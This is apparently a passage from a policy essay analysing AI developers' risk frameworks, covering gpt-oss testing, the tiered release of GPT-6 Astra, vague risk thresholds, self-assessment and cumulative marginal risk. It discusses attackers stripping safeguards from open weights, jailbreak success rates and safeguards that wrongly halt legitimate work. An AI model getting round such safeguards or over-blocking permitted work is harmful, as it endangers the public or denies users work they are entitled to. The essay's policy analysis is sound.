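The tests are good evidence that the release added little danger at the time. The researchers did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how far gpt-oss was ahead. But they acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might make the model more capable than they did. Under OpenAI's own framework, any single round of testing is a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. That matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because OpenAI can't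 withdraw gpt-oss if somebody finds a better method.

As a safeguard, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without that reduction. This shows that modest cuts to training data may achieve very little. It doesn't refute Greenblatt's proposal, which goes further by leaving dangerous virology data out altogether.

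OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a few weeks earlier and released it as a hosted service. The same rating would probably have prevented the publication of gpt-oss, because an attacker with the weights can remove some of the safeguards that OpenAI requires for a High model. Under the same threshold, a developer may therefore be able to offer hosted access to a model but not release its weights. Wallace and colleagues think even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. They write that developers will probably need new methods to keep releasing models safely, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for dangerous tasks.

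### GPT-Rosalind and GPT-6 Astra, released in tiers

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in the life sciences, to qualified customers only. OpenAI calls this trust-based access, and it relies on customers not to misuse the model. As with the drug-discovery tool, the restriction does the public little harm and mainly affects capable researchers who don't qualify. The safeguard fails if a qualified customer is dishonest or lets someone else use the account.

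GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because OpenAI wanted to sell it widely. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, when its previous models had reached only High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions during training and testing as well as in use.

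OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explained that Astra and the attack on Hugging Face had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. By then OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

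OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Only a small group of testers got its full hacking abilities, while everyone else got a version with extra safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT might have to review the flagged action, but a company's program connected directly to the model would have its task stopped.

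OpenAI's highest risk level, Critical, determined how the company handled Astra during development and which abilities each group of users received, but it did not prevent the model's release. This is a sensible use of a threshold if the safeguards work, because most of Astra's customers don't need to break into well-protected systems. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra without safeguards suggest that public safety depends heavily on keeping the safeguards on and the weights secret.

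It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 framework did not say what would be adequate for a Critical model. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still strengthening its controls around Astra, which it had already built. Less than four weeks passed between its first warning and the release. That may have been enough time, but outsiders could have judged this better if OpenAI had written a standard before Astra existed.

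### Vague levels and companies that judge themselves

OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but it doesn't state what probability of that harm is acceptable. It asks only whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A company that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and one that accepts 1 in 100,000 could both use those words. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, criticizes OpenAI for specifying no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

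Companies can reply that any figure would be a guess. Meta wrote in 2025 that testing methods were not good enough to measure precisely how much a model helps an attacker. Koessler and colleagues add that a numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. These are good reasons not to decide a release automatically from a number, but they don't justify keeping the target secret. If a company published the risk it was willing to accept, others could at least argue that the target was too high or that a particular release exceeded it.

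The numbers that companies do publish can also sound more reassuring than they are. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that responds safely to at least 80% of a set of dangerous biology requests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get past its safeguards. A model that barely met this standard would give unsafe answers to 60% of the disguised requests. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with three tries would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. Meta says it may demand more where the danger is greater, and a host may catch the attacker by other means, but the percentage of requests a model refuses still doesn't measure the probability of harm.

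A more serious weakness is that developers set the thresholds, run the tests and decide whether their own models have passed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Meta, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides. Google DeepMind (2025) promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but the company makes them itself. All these people work for, or answer to, a business that loses money when a model is late.

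Developers know their own models best, and an outside body would need their help. To make risk estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check a company's estimates or require outside assessors. It could also split the question, so that one group estimates how much a model helps someone obtain a dangerous agent and another estimates how much it helps them release it. Neither group could then easily adjust its answer to get the model approved. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, which fits the principle that a company has a weak claim to speak for the people it endangers.

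Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document that explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. But the company still relies on its own framework as the basis for defining and managing the most serious risks.

### Rules that change

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. The first version had rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agrees that society has to respond but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

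The 2025 version of Meta's framework allowed a more awkward kind of change, because the company could change a risk threshold after learning that a model had crossed it. If a model turned out to enable a threat scenario, Meta would look for other obstacles to the disaster. If it found any, it could add them to the framework as new scenarios and move the model down from Critical to High. There is some logic in this, since breaking into a network doesn't by itself cause mass casualties.

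Frameworks that never changed would be worse. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 would have been a poor basis for permanent rules, and Meta's 2026 revision covers the danger of losing control of AI systems, which the earlier version left out. As Koessler and colleagues explain, one of the main advantages of a threshold is that a company commits itself before it has a reason to find the risk acceptable. A company could preserve that advantage by publishing its reasons for each change, as Meta promises to do, and by applying the old rules to any model it has already tested.

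### How small steps add up

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.02%, and developers may publish any model that adds no more than 0.02 percentage points. After five releases that each add the maximum, the chance is 0.12%. Together the developers have exceeded a total limit of 0.1%, even though each of them followed the rule.

Risk can build up over successive releases when developers measure a model's marginal risk against whatever is already available, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Meta's old "uniquely enable" standard had this flaw, since once one model enables a harm, a second no longer enables it uniquely. DeepSeek's rule for models weaker than the best existing open-weight model has the same flaw. Wallace and colleagues relied partly on such a comparison for gpt-oss, but they warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical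 "even without any clear step change improvements". They want developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase.

A fixed baseline avoids most of the problem. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. In 2025 Meta compared a model with all existing tools, but it now compares it with what attackers could do without general-purpose AI. Under either company's current rule, a model that could help a novice start an epidemic gets the same rating even if earlier models could already give that help.

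OpenAI may nevertheless lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions should keep companies from repeatedly undercutting one another's safeguards, but they still let the least careful developer affect how careful OpenAI has to be. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

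The alternative is a limit that all developers share. American regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Similarly, a regulator could limit the total risk from AI to 0.1% a year and divide that among developers. With ten equal shares, and the same one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of misuse per user, each developer could serve 10 million people. It could serve more if it reduced the chance of misuse, or if another developer gave up part of its share.

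A shared limit is hard to apply once dangerous open-weight models are in circulation. If those models have already used up the whole 0.1%, a strict regulator would have to reject every later model that carried any risk, even if it added almost nothing to the total. Marginal risk is then a better guide to whether a single model should be released, and the regulator can do more to reduce the total risk by strengthening defences such as DNA screening and software patching. The regulator therefore has most reason to agree the shared limit with developers, including foreign ones, before anyone releases the first model that would use up much of it.
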